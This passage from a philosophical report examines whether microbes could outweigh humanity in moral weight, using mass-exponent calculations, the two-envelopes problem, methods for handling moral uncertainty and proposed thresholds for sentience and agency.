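Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges for several animals. Grilo (2025), in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, extended the assumptions behind those estimates to simpler organisms and concluded that effects on microbes far exceed effects on nematodes, which in turn far exceed effects on humans. As Grilo understands it, Bob Fischer, who led the project, thinks the method does not apply to silkworms or to anything as simple or simpler. Grilo wonders whether Rethink Priorities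 was unwilling to accept what its own assumptions implied. It may have been, but a method designed for animals with brains provides little evidence about bacteria.

### Weight as a power of mass

Body mass and resource use are the easiest features to measure. Nobody thinks that gaining weight makes a person matter more, so these features can only be stand-ins for the size or complexity of whatever does matter. They can still show how the discounting reply works, because a bacterium has mass and uses resources. The following calculation is original to this report.

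Suppose an individual's moral weight is (m/M)^k, where m is its mass, M is a human's mass, and k sets how steeply moral weight rises with mass. At k = 1, a creature with half the mass has half the moral weight. As creatures get smaller, moral weight falls more slowly than mass if k is below 1 (a sublinear relationship) and faster than mass if k is above 1 (a superlinear one).

A class with total mass B has B/m members, so its total weight is (B/m) × (m/M)^k. Humanity's total is H/M, where H is the mass of all humans. Dividing one by the other gives

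class total ÷ human total = (B/H) × (m/M)^(k−1)

Bar-On and colleagues estimate that bacteria contain 70 billion tonnes of carbon and humans about 0.06 billion. A bacterium of 10^-12 grams has about 2 × 10^-17 times the mass of a 60-kilogram human.

| k | Weight of one bacterium | Bacteria's total as a multiple of humanity's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 × 10^-9 | 260 billion |
| 0.75 | 3 × 10^-13 | 17 million |
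| 1 | 2 × 10^-17 | 1,200 |
| 1.18 | 2 × 10^-20 | about 1 |
| 1.25 | 1.3 × 10^-21 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 9 × 10^-26 | 0.000005 |

If an individual's moral weight is proportional to its mass raised to the power k, a modest change in k can reverse whether bacteria outweigh humanity. At k = 1, bacteria have about 1,200 times the total weight of humans, but when k is above about 1.18, humans have more. Raising k from 0.75 to 1.25 reduces the ratio of bacterial to human weight by a factor of 200 million.

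Errors in the inputs matter much less, because the masses of a bacterium and a human are so far apart that a small change in k makes up for a large error in the biomass. The figure of 70 billion tonnes is probably too high. *A global perspective on bacterial diversity in the terrestrial deep subsurface* describes later modelling that puts bacteria and archaea in the deep subsurface at 23 to 31 billion tonnes of carbon, half of what earlier work had suggested. *The sizes of life* (Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues, 2023) gives about 28 billion tonnes for all bacteria and 0.055 billion for humans, with 2 × 10^-14 grams of carbon in a typical cell and about 8,000 grams in a typical human. On those figures, bacteria have 500 times the total weight of humans at k = 1, and the crossover is at 1.15. Even if the 70 billion figure were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the crossover would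 stay between 1.12 and 1.24.

Anyone who wants humans to come first cannot base moral weight on body mass. In Tekwa and colleagues' data, livestock have about twice as much carbon as humans, and a typical farm animal is heavier than a person, so livestock have more total moral weight than humans at any k above about 0.3. Bacteria have more than humans at any k below 1.15, so no value of k puts humans ahead of both. Forest plants have 6,000 times our carbon, and raising k increases their lead because a typical tree is far heavier than a human.

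The same formula works for any other quantity if we substitute it for mass throughout. Grilo points out in his comments on Buhler's essay that if metabolic rate is itself a power of mass, then a weight based on metabolic rate is also a weight based on mass with a different exponent, so choosing between the two matters less than choosing the exponent. If we use neurons, the formula gives bacteria no weight, but soil nematodes can still outweigh humans. Grilo estimates that they have 169 times as many neurons in total as humans do. With 302 neurons in a nematode and 86 billion in a person, nematodes together outweigh us until k reaches about 1.26.

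### Many small agents or one large one

Whoever owns the hardware can choose to run many small software agents or a few large ones, whereas biology has fixed the number and size of bacteria. Let C be a fixed stock of computing power, and let each agent use an amount c of it, so that there are C/c agents. If an agent's weight is proportional to c^k, the total weight is proportional to C × c^(k−1). This total is greatest with the smallest possible agents when k is below 1, and with a single agent using all the computing power when k is above 1.

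For example, take hardware that could run a million human-sized minds, each with a weight of 1. The owner could instead run a billion times as many minimal agents, or one giant mind.

| k | 10^15 minimal agents | One million human-sized minds | One giant mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1.5 | 32 | 1 million | 1 billion |

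Human-sized minds never beat all other sizes, and they tie with them only when k is exactly 1. Shulman and Bostrom reach the same conclusion by comparing how fast welfare and construction cost rise with the size of a mind. If welfare rises more slowly than cost, they say, insects may already have far more capacity for welfare than humanity does, and vast populations of "minimally qualifying digital minds" would take precedence over both. If welfare rises faster than cost, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare.

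Human-sized minds would be the best use of the hardware only if weight per unit of computing power peaked at our size, so weight would have to rise faster than computing power below the human level and more slowly above it. Shulman and Bostrom think this coincidence somewhat unlikely from an impartial point of view, though they allow that it might arise more naturally if the concept of well-being is anchored in human experience. They also note that many theories of consciousness, once stated precisely enough to program, seem to allow extremely minimal implementations. That matters most when k is below 1, because the best size is then the smallest one that qualifies.

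The published estimates for animals behave like a sublinear curve. Grilo (2023), in *Welfare ranges per calorie consumption*, divided Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges by each animal's energy use. A bee has 4,880 times as much welfare range per calorie as a human. Pigs have slightly less than half as much as humans, but the other five species he looked at all have more than humans. On these figures, a fixed supply of food would support the greatest total welfare range if it all went to bees.

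A single being at the large end of the scale could also swamp everyone else. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains so much from whatever others give up that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom replace the term with two more exact ones. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a super-patient has a superhuman level of moral status. The distinction matches Schukraft's, and a unitarian can accept that super-beneficiaries are possible while denying that super-patients are.

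Minimal agents don't fit either term well. Shulman and Bostrom's list of ways to create super-beneficiaries begins with the ease of copying software, which increases a population's total claims without increasing any one member's. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that this conflates two ideas, that one digital mind might outweigh a human and that many together might. The criticism is fair, because the two ideas need different replies. Refusing to add small claims together answers the case of 10^15 minimal agents, but not that of a single giant mind with an enormous claim.

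Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for the case where digital minds would gain far more from resources than we would: digital minds get 99.99% and humans keep 0.01%. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans might still get more than 90% of what they would want from having everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically richer. The same split with bacteria would leave humans with only 0.01% of what we have now, because giving bacteria the Earth would not create wealth for anyone.

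### Whether a steep curve is ad hoc

Setting k at 1.3 would keep bacteria from outweighing humanity, but the obvious objection is that this result is the only reason to choose that value. We can test the objection by imagining 10^40 bacteria, each exactly like the ones we have, which would move the crossover from 1.18 to 1.8. Someone who then raised k to 2 would be claiming that each bacterium matters less because others exist. Someone with an independent reason for k = 1.3 would keep it and accept that 10^40 bacteria outweigh us.

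There are some independent reasons for a steep curve. Schukraft describes what Elizabeth Harman calls combination effects, in which a property raises a being's status only if the being also has certain others. Caring for one's young might count for more in an animal that can choose to do it than in one that does it by instinct. If several capacities multiply each other's value in this way, a mind with a little of each has much less than a proportionate share of weight. Kagan's view could also make the curve steeper. If welfare range and status each grew as size to the power 0.7, their product would grow as size to the power 1.4, which is enough for humans to outweigh bacteria in total.

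Schukraft warns that if a being has high status merely because it has a large capacity for welfare, multiplying the two counts the same fact twice. On the hierarchical view, status must therefore rest on something else, such as rational choice. Even then, the view makes a steep curve defensible but doesn't specify an exponent, so it doesn't show that the curve is steep enough.

The available numerical estimates suggest a much shallower curve. Grilo finds that raising neuron counts to the power 0.188 reproduces Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges very well, once those ranges are adjusted for the probability that the animal is sentient. If the pattern continued down to nematodes, each would have about a fortieth of a person's moral weight. Fischer's doubts about simple organisms apply to this extrapolation too, but these estimates are hard to cite as evidence for k above 1.

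A steep curve also gives enormous weight to very large minds. At k = 1.3, a mind about 43 million times the size of a human's would outweigh everyone alive. Someone could stop both bacteria and giant minds from swamping humans by making the curve steep up to human size and shallow beyond it, but Shulman and Bostrom find this kink suspicious. A person could defend it by arguing that some important capacity becomes complete at the human level, but they would need to name the capacity and explain why more of it adds so little.

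### Degree of sentience and probability of sentience

Arguments for helping very small animals usually cite their numbers and the evidence that they feel something. Buhler argues that this evidence doesn't settle which animals should come first. We could be certain that shrimp and insects feel pain, and that they are as badly off as they could possibly be, and still think they feel it so slightly that larger animals take priority. To settle the priority, we need to know how large the animals' welfare ranges are. He stresses that people who put larger animals first need an argument about welfare ranges just as much.

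The philosopher Derek Shiller replied that a small brain is weak evidence that a creature's feelings are faint. He is inclined to think that how good or bad an experience is depends on the role it plays in the creature's mind, for instance how strongly it grabs the creature's attention. A pain that takes over a shrimp's whole mind would then be about as bad for the shrimp as an overwhelming pain is for us. On this view, a shrimp's small brain makes it much more likely that the shrimp feels nothing, but not much more likely that it feels only faintly. Zucco compares a simple mind to a keyboard that has few keys, each of which can still be struck hard.

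Grilo finds this hard to believe, because it seems to imply that a human the size of a galaxy would have no more welfare than an ordinary one. He treats pain more like a physical quantity, which a larger system can have more of. Michael St. Jules suggests a view in between, on which a creature with more detailed experience has more attention for pain to take up, much as a screen with more pixels has more to fill. He suspects that the choice between this view and Shiller's depends on how we decide to value experience, and that no fact about brains would settle it. If he is right, k is partly an ethical choice, and even complete knowledge of bacteria would not determine it.

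Buhler also doubts that we can assume a creature's welfare range equals ours just because we don't know what it is. One of his reasons is that this assumption depends on which unit we choose. Anyone who gives every welfare subject the same weight by default has to explain why we shouldn't do the same for every cell.

If Shiller is right, microbes pose a different form of the problem. In the small-weight form, we can hope that a bacterium's weight is below 8 × 10^-21. On Shiller's view, a bacterium that feels anything could have a weight close to a human's, and the only small number left is the probability that it feels anything. A person could then no longer rely on a steep curve and would have to defend a probability below about 10^-20. Someone who thinks Shiller might be right faces a milder version of this difficulty, because even a small chance of a large weight can dominate an average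 over the possible weights.

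## Averaging over uncertain weights and rival moral theories

Almost everyone who thinks about a microbe's moral weight ends up with several figures that seem more or less believable, and the obvious next step is to average them. Tomasik did this in his wager on bacteria, which made them worth 5 × 10^18 humans. He notes on Reducing Suffering that the same method gave him a lower figure for insects.

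The wager combined two kinds of doubt. His 10^-8 chance that bacteria are sentient expresses a doubt about bacteria, and whether anything in them amounts to feeling. His 10^-2 chance of then weighing them about as much as large animals expresses a doubt about ethics, since someone who knew everything about a bacterium could still wonder how much to care about a mind that small. Tomasik now thinks that averaging is a sound way to handle doubt about facts but breaks down for doubt about values. (He has also come to think that many disagreements about consciousness are themselves mostly ethical. If so, even the 10^-8 is partly a doubt about values.)

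### Two elephants and one human

Tomasik explains the problem on Reducing Suffering with a choice between sparing two elephants a temporary pain and sparing one human the same pain. You give even odds to two views. On one, every animal counts equally. On the other, weight is proportional to the number of neurons, and an elephant has a quarter as many as a human. (Tomasik knows that this elephant figure is outdated and keeps it for the sake of the example.)

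| | If animals count equally | If weight follows neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elephants, measured in humans | 2 | ½ | 1.25 |
| One human, measured in pairs of elephants | ½ | 2 | 1.25 |

The elephants are worth more than the human if we measure value in humans, but less if we measure it in elephants, even though both rows use the same views and probabilities.

This reversal is the two-envelopes problem, named after a puzzle about money. You hold one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much as the other. The envelope you don't hold contains either double your amount or half of it, so on average it seems to contain 1.25 times as much, and you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. If the envelopes actually contain $10 and $20, swapping either gains or loses you $10. The gain looked bigger than the loss because "your amount" meant $10 in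 one case and $20 in the other.

When the doubt is purely factual, we can avoid the mistake by keeping the unit constant. Suppose we know that pleasure consists of neurons firing in certain parts of the brain. Scientists have measured the rate in humans and call it 1. They haven't measured elephants, but think two elephants together are equally likely to come to ½ or 2. The elephants' expected pleasure is then 1.25. Using the elephants as the unit instead can't overturn this result, because the human figure is known and the elephants' is not.

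There is no such constant when the doubt is about values. A moral theory may hold that two elephants matter half as much as a human, but the numbers used to express this are arbitrary, since 1 and ½ express the same view as 1,000 and 500. Suppose we use the larger pair for the neuron view and keep 1 and 2 for the view on which animals count equally. The human's expected value is now 500.5 and the elephants' is 251, so the human takes priority. Tomasik thinks no fact could settle which scale is right. He compares the case to doubt between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on lying, where nobody would expect to find a natural exchange rate. On his account, two utilitarian views that differ only in their numbers are no easier to combine.

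### The reversal with 10^30 microbes

Suppose someone gives even odds to two views, one on which a microbe has 10^-6 of a human's moral weight and one on which it has 10^-26. Measured in human units, a microbe's average weight is about 5 × 10^-7, so 10^30 microbes count for as much as 5 × 10^23 humans, about 60 trillion times the 8 billion who exist. Measured in microbe units, a human is worth either 10^6 or 10^26 microbes, which averages to about 5 × 10^25. The 8 billion humans then count for as much as 4 × 10^35 microbes, about 400,000 times the 10^30 that exist.

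These sums differ only in how they scale the two views against each other. Let s be the value of a human on the low-weight view divided by the value of a human on the high-weight view. Measuring in human units sets s to 1. Measuring in microbe units gives a microbe the same value on both views, which makes s 10^20. If the two views are equally likely, humans outweigh microbes whenever s is above about 1.25 × 10^14.

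For nearly any probabilities assigned to the two views, the choice of unit determines whether microbes outweigh humans. With s at 1, microbes outweigh humans unless the high-weight view has a probability below 8 × 10^-15. With s at 10^20, humans outweigh microbes unless the low-weight view has a probability below about one in 800,000.

Anyone unsure how steeply moral weight rises with body mass has the same problem. Bacteria have 17 million times humanity's total moral weight if the exponent k is 0.75, and 0.08 times if it is 1.25. If the two values are equally likely, the ratio of bacteria's total to humanity's averages 8.5 million, but the ratio of humanity's total to bacteria's averages about six.

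The reversal doesn't affect the small-weight form of the microbe argument when the weight is known, or the small-chance form when the chance is purely a chance of sentience. Someone who has settled on a weight of 10^-18 has nothing to average over, and microbes outweigh humanity 125 to 1 in any unit. Someone who thinks that sentience is all or nothing, and that a sentient microbe would have some known weight, is unsure only whether microbes are sentient. Tomasik accepts that the wager can work in that case. So the two-envelopes problem weakens the case for microbes only where people are unsure how much a given kind of mind matters.

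Tomasik considers accepting both rival views at once, with a formula that values each individual at a fixed amount, w, plus an amount that grows with brain size. This does not avoid the problem if we are unsure whether w is 1 or 10^100, because we would then have to average over w. He also doubts the formula itself because, unless w is trivially small, it gives an insect and a bacterium nearly the same value.

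He prefers a graded scale on which bacteria have a minute weight. He would probably let vast numbers of them die to spare one mouse, or even one mosquito. If a mosquito has a millionth of a human's weight, one mosquito must outweigh more than 125 trillion bacteria for humanity to outweigh 10^30 of them.

### Keeping the human value fixed

Some animal welfare researchers think the human unit is the right one and that the reversal is therefore an illusion. They argue that we know how bad a burn feels from having been burned, and that learning more about brains would not change this. Headaches would not become milder if neuroscientists found that humans have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion. A theory of how feeling depends on the brain is meant to explain an experience whose badness we already know. When two such theories disagree about how a human compares with a chicken, we are uncertain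 about how much the chicken feels. The human's value should stay the same in both, as it did in the factual version of the elephant case.

We can test this by asking what we would revise if we learned the true ratio. Someone who found out that a microbe has 10^-26 of a human's moral weight would presumably think less of microbes, rather than conclude that people matter 10^20 times as much as they had supposed. The microbe unit also fails outright if there is any chance that a microbe's weight is exactly zero. A human might then be worth infinitely many microbes, so the average value of a human in microbe units would be infinite whatever else we believed.

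Measuring weights in human units favours whichever class is most numerous. When the possible weights span many orders of magnitude, the highest one accounts for nearly all of the average. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a microbe's weight is 10^-6 and is otherwise sure that microbes weigh nothing. The expected total is still 10^15, more than 100,000 times humanity's. To keep humans ahead, they would have to be extremely confident that the highest figures are wrong, and the evidence about minds as simple as a microbe's can hardly support that much confidence.

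Critics of using human experience as the unit imagine a human and an alien who meet in space, each with a companion in danger. Each thinks it equally likely that the other species feels half as much or twice as much as their own. Taking their own experience as the unit, each concludes that the other species counts for 1.25 times as much, and so tries to save the other's companion. It is strange that both should reach this conclusion when their situations are symmetrical. Defenders reply that each knows only their own experience, and that people with different evidence can reasonably disagree. Microbes can't make such calculations, so this disagreement can't arise with them. But the alien case suggests that the extra quarter comes from the choice of unit and is not evidence about who feels more.

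First-hand knowledge may fix the value of a human's pleasure and pain across theories about the brain. But someone who is unsure whether welfare consists of feelings or of getting what one wants must also decide how a headache compares with a ruined plan, and they can fix the value of only one of these. The usual reason for giving an unfeeling bacterium any weight is that it pursues a goal, and we can't work out how much that pursuit is worth from knowing how much a burn hurts.

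### Separate budgets

A person who finds no unit convincing can still act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, faced this problem with farm animals. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he noted that some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, while others put it at 1–10% of a human's or more. Under his approach, a funder divides its money among such outlooks and spends each share on whatever does the most good by that outlook's own measure.

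A foundation with $100 million could set aside $1 million for an outlook that puts microbes first. That share would stay at $1 million however many microbes there are.

The approach has no rule for how large the shares should be. If every outlook gets an equal share, a funder could increase the money for microbes by listing soil microbes and ocean microbes as separate outlooks. Giving each outlook a share in proportion to its probability avoids this, but separate budgets still don't help with choices that can't be split, such as whether a space agency sterilises a probe or leaves live bacteria on it. Strict budgets also waste opportunities, because they prevent moving money from one outlook's share to another's even when the move would do far more good by the second outlook's standards and almost no harm by the first's.

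### When one theory has more at stake

The choice of unit matters even more when the rival views disagree about what gives a being moral status. Suppose someone is 99% confident that only sentient beings matter and that microbes aren't sentient. They give the remaining 1% to a view on which agency is enough for moral status and a microbe has a moral weight of 10^-12. In human units, the expected total for 10^30 microbes is 0.01 × 10^-12 × 10^30 = 10^16, over a million times humanity's. The agency view determines the result at any probability above about one in 125 million, because far more is at stake if it is true.

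In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend the rule behind this sum. An option's choice-worthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to that theory. To follow the rule, we multiply the option's choice-worthiness under each theory by our confidence in that theory, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord recommend the rule when it can be followed, which requires measuring choice-worthiness on a common scale across theories.

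Some moral theories seem to have no common scale for comparing their stakes. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) compare total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism. If we assume that the two give equal importance to welfare in a world with one person, then in a world of billions the stakes are large on the total view and tiny on the average view, so the total view decides almost every practical question about population. If we instead assume that they give it equal importance in a world of 10^100 people, the average view decides almost everything.

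A judgement that two theories share can fail to give them a common unit, because it may imply different exchange rates in different cases. *Moral Uncertainty* illustrates this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. The two theories agree that saving both women is twice as good as saving one. If both are 16, saving one is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. If both are 64, it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

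Likewise, saving two people is twice as good as saving one on both the agency view and the sentience view. The sum that gave microbes 10^16 also depends on a human having the same value on both. That would be reasonable if both views valued people for the same reason, but the agency view values them for what they pursue and the sentience view for what they feel. We could equally assume that the total value of everyone who matters on Earth is the same on both views. A human would then be worth about 10^-8 as much on the agency view as on the sentience view, and humans would outweigh microbes by roughly 99 to 1, which is just the odds we gave the two views.

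### Giving each theory an equal say

If there is no fact about how two theories compare, we are left to choose a scale that favours neither. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Tomasik applies this to the elephants example, with 0 for a world where all three animals suffer and 1 for a world where none do. Helping the elephants scores ⅔ if animals count equally and ⅓ if weight follows neurons. Helping the human scores ⅓ and ⅔ respectively. Both average ½, so the rule ranks the two options equally.

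Lockhart's rule gives too much power to theories that sort actions into two classes. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Sophie, who is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people to live in agony up to saving ten billion lives. She gives the other 1% to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Lockhart's rule matches the two theories at their extremes, so it treats the lie as being as bad on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. The rule therefore requires Sophie to tell the truth, and would do so even if she gave absolutism only 0.000001%.

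MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend matching the variance of the theories instead. Variance is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean, so it depends on every option, not just the extremes. They normalise a theory by subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They give two arguments for this. First, a theory's influence can be measured by how far its values are from treating all options alike, and that distance equals the standard deviation. Second, a slight increase in our confidence in a theory improves our choices by that theory's own standard, and only variance normalisation makes this improvement the same for every theory.

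Take a funder who can help humans, help microbes, or choose a compromise that achieves 90% of what each view wants.

| Option | Value on the human-first view | Value on the microbe-first view |
|---|---|---|
| Help humans | 1 | 0 |
| Help microbes | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The columns have the same variance, so normalising them changes nothing important. If the funder gives each view 50%, the compromise wins, with 0.9 against 0.5 for either of the others. If the funder gives the microbe-first view only 1%, helping humans wins with 0.99. Multiplying the number of microbes by ten billion would change neither result, provided the human-first view still put humans first. This prevents swamping, but it also means that numbers barely affect the answer, even though the question is about numbers. Anyone who thinks more is at stake if microbes matter will see this as a mistake.

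Normalising also requires a decision about how to count options. In one example from *Moral Uncertainty*, two theories each have a variance of 54 across four options. When we split one option into two that don't differ morally, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the theories no longer have equal influence. We can fix this by giving each option a size and dividing that size when we split the option. But somebody still has to choose the sizes, and a funder who gave larger sizes to options affecting microbes would change how much influence each theory has.

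A deeper objection, from Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is that methods that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory we have any confidence in. Normalising within each choice can have this result. When there are only two options and two theories that disagree, it favours the option preferred by whichever theory we find more likely. Suppose a funder leans slightly towards the human-first view on Monday and makes a choice that gains 1 unit by that view's standard but loses 10 by the microbe-first standard. On Tuesday, after reading a new argument, the funder leans slightly the other way and makes a choice that gains 1 by the microbe-first standard but loses 10 by the human-first one. Together, the two choices lose 9 by each standard, while the opposite choices would have gained 9 by each.

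### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Bargaining between the theories could avoid losses like these. In a moral parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is, and the delegates negotiate over what to do. Tomasik prefers this to averaging. If he thought a chicken equally likely to matter ⅔ or 1/10 as much as a human, he would imagine one faction for each figure and let them divide his resources between their preferred projects, rather than use the average of 0.38.

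A standard way to model such a deal, due to the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the factions' gains together. Suppose the microbe-first faction has a share p of the delegates, and x is the fraction of the budget that goes to microbes. If each faction's gain is proportional to the money it gets, and both get nothing without a deal, the best deal maximises

x^p × (1 − x)^(1−p)

The maximum is at x = p, so a faction with 1% of the delegates gets 1% of the budget. Multiplying one faction's values by a trillion multiplies the whole expression by a constant, which doesn't change the best x, so no one has to decide whether to measure in humans or microbes.

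The delegates can also trade, unlike a funder with fixed budgets. The human-first faction cares little how people dispose of dead plants, as long as humans are no worse off, whereas Tomasik thinks that burning organic matter rather than letting it rot prevents a great deal of bacterial suffering. A microbe-first faction that shared his view could ask for burning and give up its votes on antibiotics in return. Tomasik leaves out the carbon dioxide from burning, however, and the deal might collapse once it was counted. The outcome also depends on what would happen if talks failed, because a faction that could do a lot on its own can demand more. We therefore have to decide what each theory could do alone before the bargaining starts.

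Neither a parliament nor normalisation helps when the doubt is about facts, because every delegate then has the same doubt. Suppose a delegate holds the total view and gives a 10^-8 chance that microbes are sentient and each have the moral weight of a human. The expected weight of 10^30 microbes is then equal to that of 10^22 humans, so the delegate puts microbes first. If most delegates think this way, the rest have too few votes to bargain against them.

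## Thresholds below which an agent does not count

A delegate who gives bacteria a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of sentience puts them first because there are so many of them. Most people would say that bacteria are too simple to count, or too unlikely to feel anything. They give each bacterium a weight of zero, so they don't have to justify a specific tiny weight such as 10^-25.

Two rules could justify giving a being zero moral weight. A capacity threshold gives no weight to any being below some level of agency or sentience. An evidence threshold excludes beings when the evidence for their moral status is too weak to guide action, even though some of them may matter a great deal.

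A capacity threshold can answer the small-weight form of the problem. An evidence threshold can't, because someone who is sure that pursuing a goal is enough for moral status already has all the evidence they need about bacteria. In the small-chance form, an evidence threshold does exclude microbes, but any doubt about where a capacity threshold lies lets them back in. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-million chance to the line lying below bacteria, in which case each would weigh 10^-12. The expected total is 10^12, or 125 times humanity's. (They could object to the unit in which this sum measures weight, since their doubt is about values.)

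### Evidence thresholds for sentience

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who works on AI welfare at Eleos AI, argue that we owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. They compare ignoring such a chance to drunk driving, which is wrong even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. For the sake of argument, they take "non-negligible" to mean at least one in a thousand, a high figure chosen to be generous to sceptics. They think the right one is much lower, and report that philosophers who accept such a cutoff generally put it between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion (10^16). Tomasik's 10^-8 for bacteria would pass a cutoff at the lower end of that range.

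A being that passes Sebo and Long's test may still get less weight than a human. They suggest setting its weight by multiplying the chance that it is conscious by how much welfare it could have if it were. They also allow the cutoff to apply to the chance that a being has moral status multiplied by the chance that an action would harm it if it does. If both chances are one in forty, the combined chance is one in 1,600, which is below the cutoff, so we may ignore the risk.

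The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, classifies systems by the quality of the evidence for sentience rather than by its probability. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short is an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch counts adult insects as candidates, nematodes, spiders, snails and insect larvae as investigation priorities, and plants and microbes as neither. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) explains that the aim is to ask which of these categories a system belongs to instead of whether it is sentient,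 because we can answer the question about categories now.

Microbes fail the first condition because Birch requires positive evidence. He says that being unable to rule sentience out is too low a bar, because at present it would exclude nothing. He thinks all the theories with enough support to guide policy tie sentience to the forebrain, the midbrain or something that works like one of them. He compares the case to brain death, where many of the person's cells are still alive but doctors may take organs from a registered donor without anyone asking whether the cells feel it. Birch also checked some of the evidence scientists have offered for sentience in single-celled organisms. One claim about avoidance learning was based on anecdotal observations, made in the early 1900s, of a pond organism, and a claim about free will in *E. coli* was based on a playful remark in a magazine article.

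Microbes fail the second condition even more clearly. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik wonders whether it is more painful for a bacterium to be toasted or to dissolve in stomach acid. Nobody knows how to find out, so nobody could design a precaution. But this condition can also exclude beings that are quite likely to be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some investigation priorities may be just as sentient as the candidates but have been studied less.

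They also doubt that words like "realistic" and "rich enough" set a clear standard. Some scientists think the evidence supports sentience in plants and bacteria, and it isn't obvious why their theories are speculative while midbrain theories are not. Lakhany, in a commentary on Birch's book, presents the problem as a dilemma. If the standard is broad enough to be neutral between theories of consciousness, it includes every living thing and gives no guidance. If it requires the usual scientific evidence, it rules out from the start biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, because on that view such evidence is irrelevant.

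Birch answers that biopsychists can accept his line as a rule for now, provided they recognise that their own view is speculative. But a convinced biopsychist won't recognise that, so Lakhany seems right that the line is not neutral. This matters less to someone who wants to exclude microbes and never promised neutrality.

### What a line for agency would require

Replacing "sentience" with "agency" in Birch's definition is not enough to create an evidence threshold for agency, because the evidence that bacteria pursue goals is already very good, so they would pass. Anyone setting such a threshold would first have to specify which kind of agency counts, and only then assess how strong the evidence is that a system has it.

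The nearest proposal is in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), which argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, "robustly agentic" or both, and that AI companies therefore already have responsibilities. "Robustly" sets a capacity threshold, and "realistic possibility" adds an evidence threshold. How many simple programs the line would exclude depends almost entirely on how demanding the standard for "robustly" is.

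*Boundaries of Consideration* (Godfrey-Smith 2023) discusses two philosophers who base the moral claims of animals on agency. Christine Korsgaard holds that an animal has these claims because it represents its surroundings through its senses and acts on what it represents. Martha Nussbaum holds that it is unjust to thwart an animal's "significant striving". Both restrict their views to sentient beings, which excludes plants and microbes.

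Godfrey-Smith doubts that agency itself supplies this restriction. When researchers played a recording of a flying bee to evening primroses, the flowers made sweeter nectar within three minutes. The plants were pursuing their own good by tracking their surroundings. Nussbaum contrasts creatures that feel drawn to what is good for them with automata that respond mechanically, but Godfrey-Smith thinks many organisms without feelings fit neither description. He also ends up requiring sentience, because in his view agency does not matter without it, but he presents this as a reasonable choice that we are not forced to make.

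Birch's work on nematodes suggests another possible threshold. The worm *C. elegans* will cross a dry surface that harms it to reach an attractive smell, but only if it is hungry enough. Hunger probably just dampens the worm's threat detection, through a single connection between two neurons, rather than making it weigh the cost against the benefit. Bees choosing between hot feeders seem to do something more complicated, comparing the options before they approach either one. Birch treats this kind of comparison as a marker of sentience, but someone with an agency-based view could make it the test of moral status, which would exclude bacteria and probably nematodes.

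This threshold might not exclude software, however. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of a chess program, which weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board. If so, the threshold would exclude the 10^30 microbes that already exist but include programs that anyone with a computer can copy.

### Whether nature offers a place for the line

Capacity thresholds face the jump problem, which is that a small difference in capacity has to explain why one being counts and another does not. If agency and sentience develop by small steps, a being just below the threshold will be almost identical to one just above it.

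Birch's discussion of insect larvae shows how small the steps can be. A black soldier fly larva goes through six stages as its brain develops, shedding its skin between them. Later stages are more likely to be sentient than earlier ones, but we know of no reason to think that feeling begins at a particular moult, such as the third.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of gradualism about sentience. According to partial gradualism, a minimal kind of sentience appears at a definite point and comes in degrees from there. According to complete gradualism, there is no such point, and for some creatures, whether they are sentient has no yes-or-no answer. Of the two, only partial gradualism provides a natural place to set a capacity threshold, although it doesn't tell us which animals are past it.

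Tomasik is a complete gradualist, and his scale gives even bacteria a tiny weight. He considers the suggestion that some component of consciousness is either on or off, with degrees only once it is on. He replies that no single trait is likely to capture everything that moves us about a mind in agony, and that if one did, we would probably find something like it in much simpler systems.

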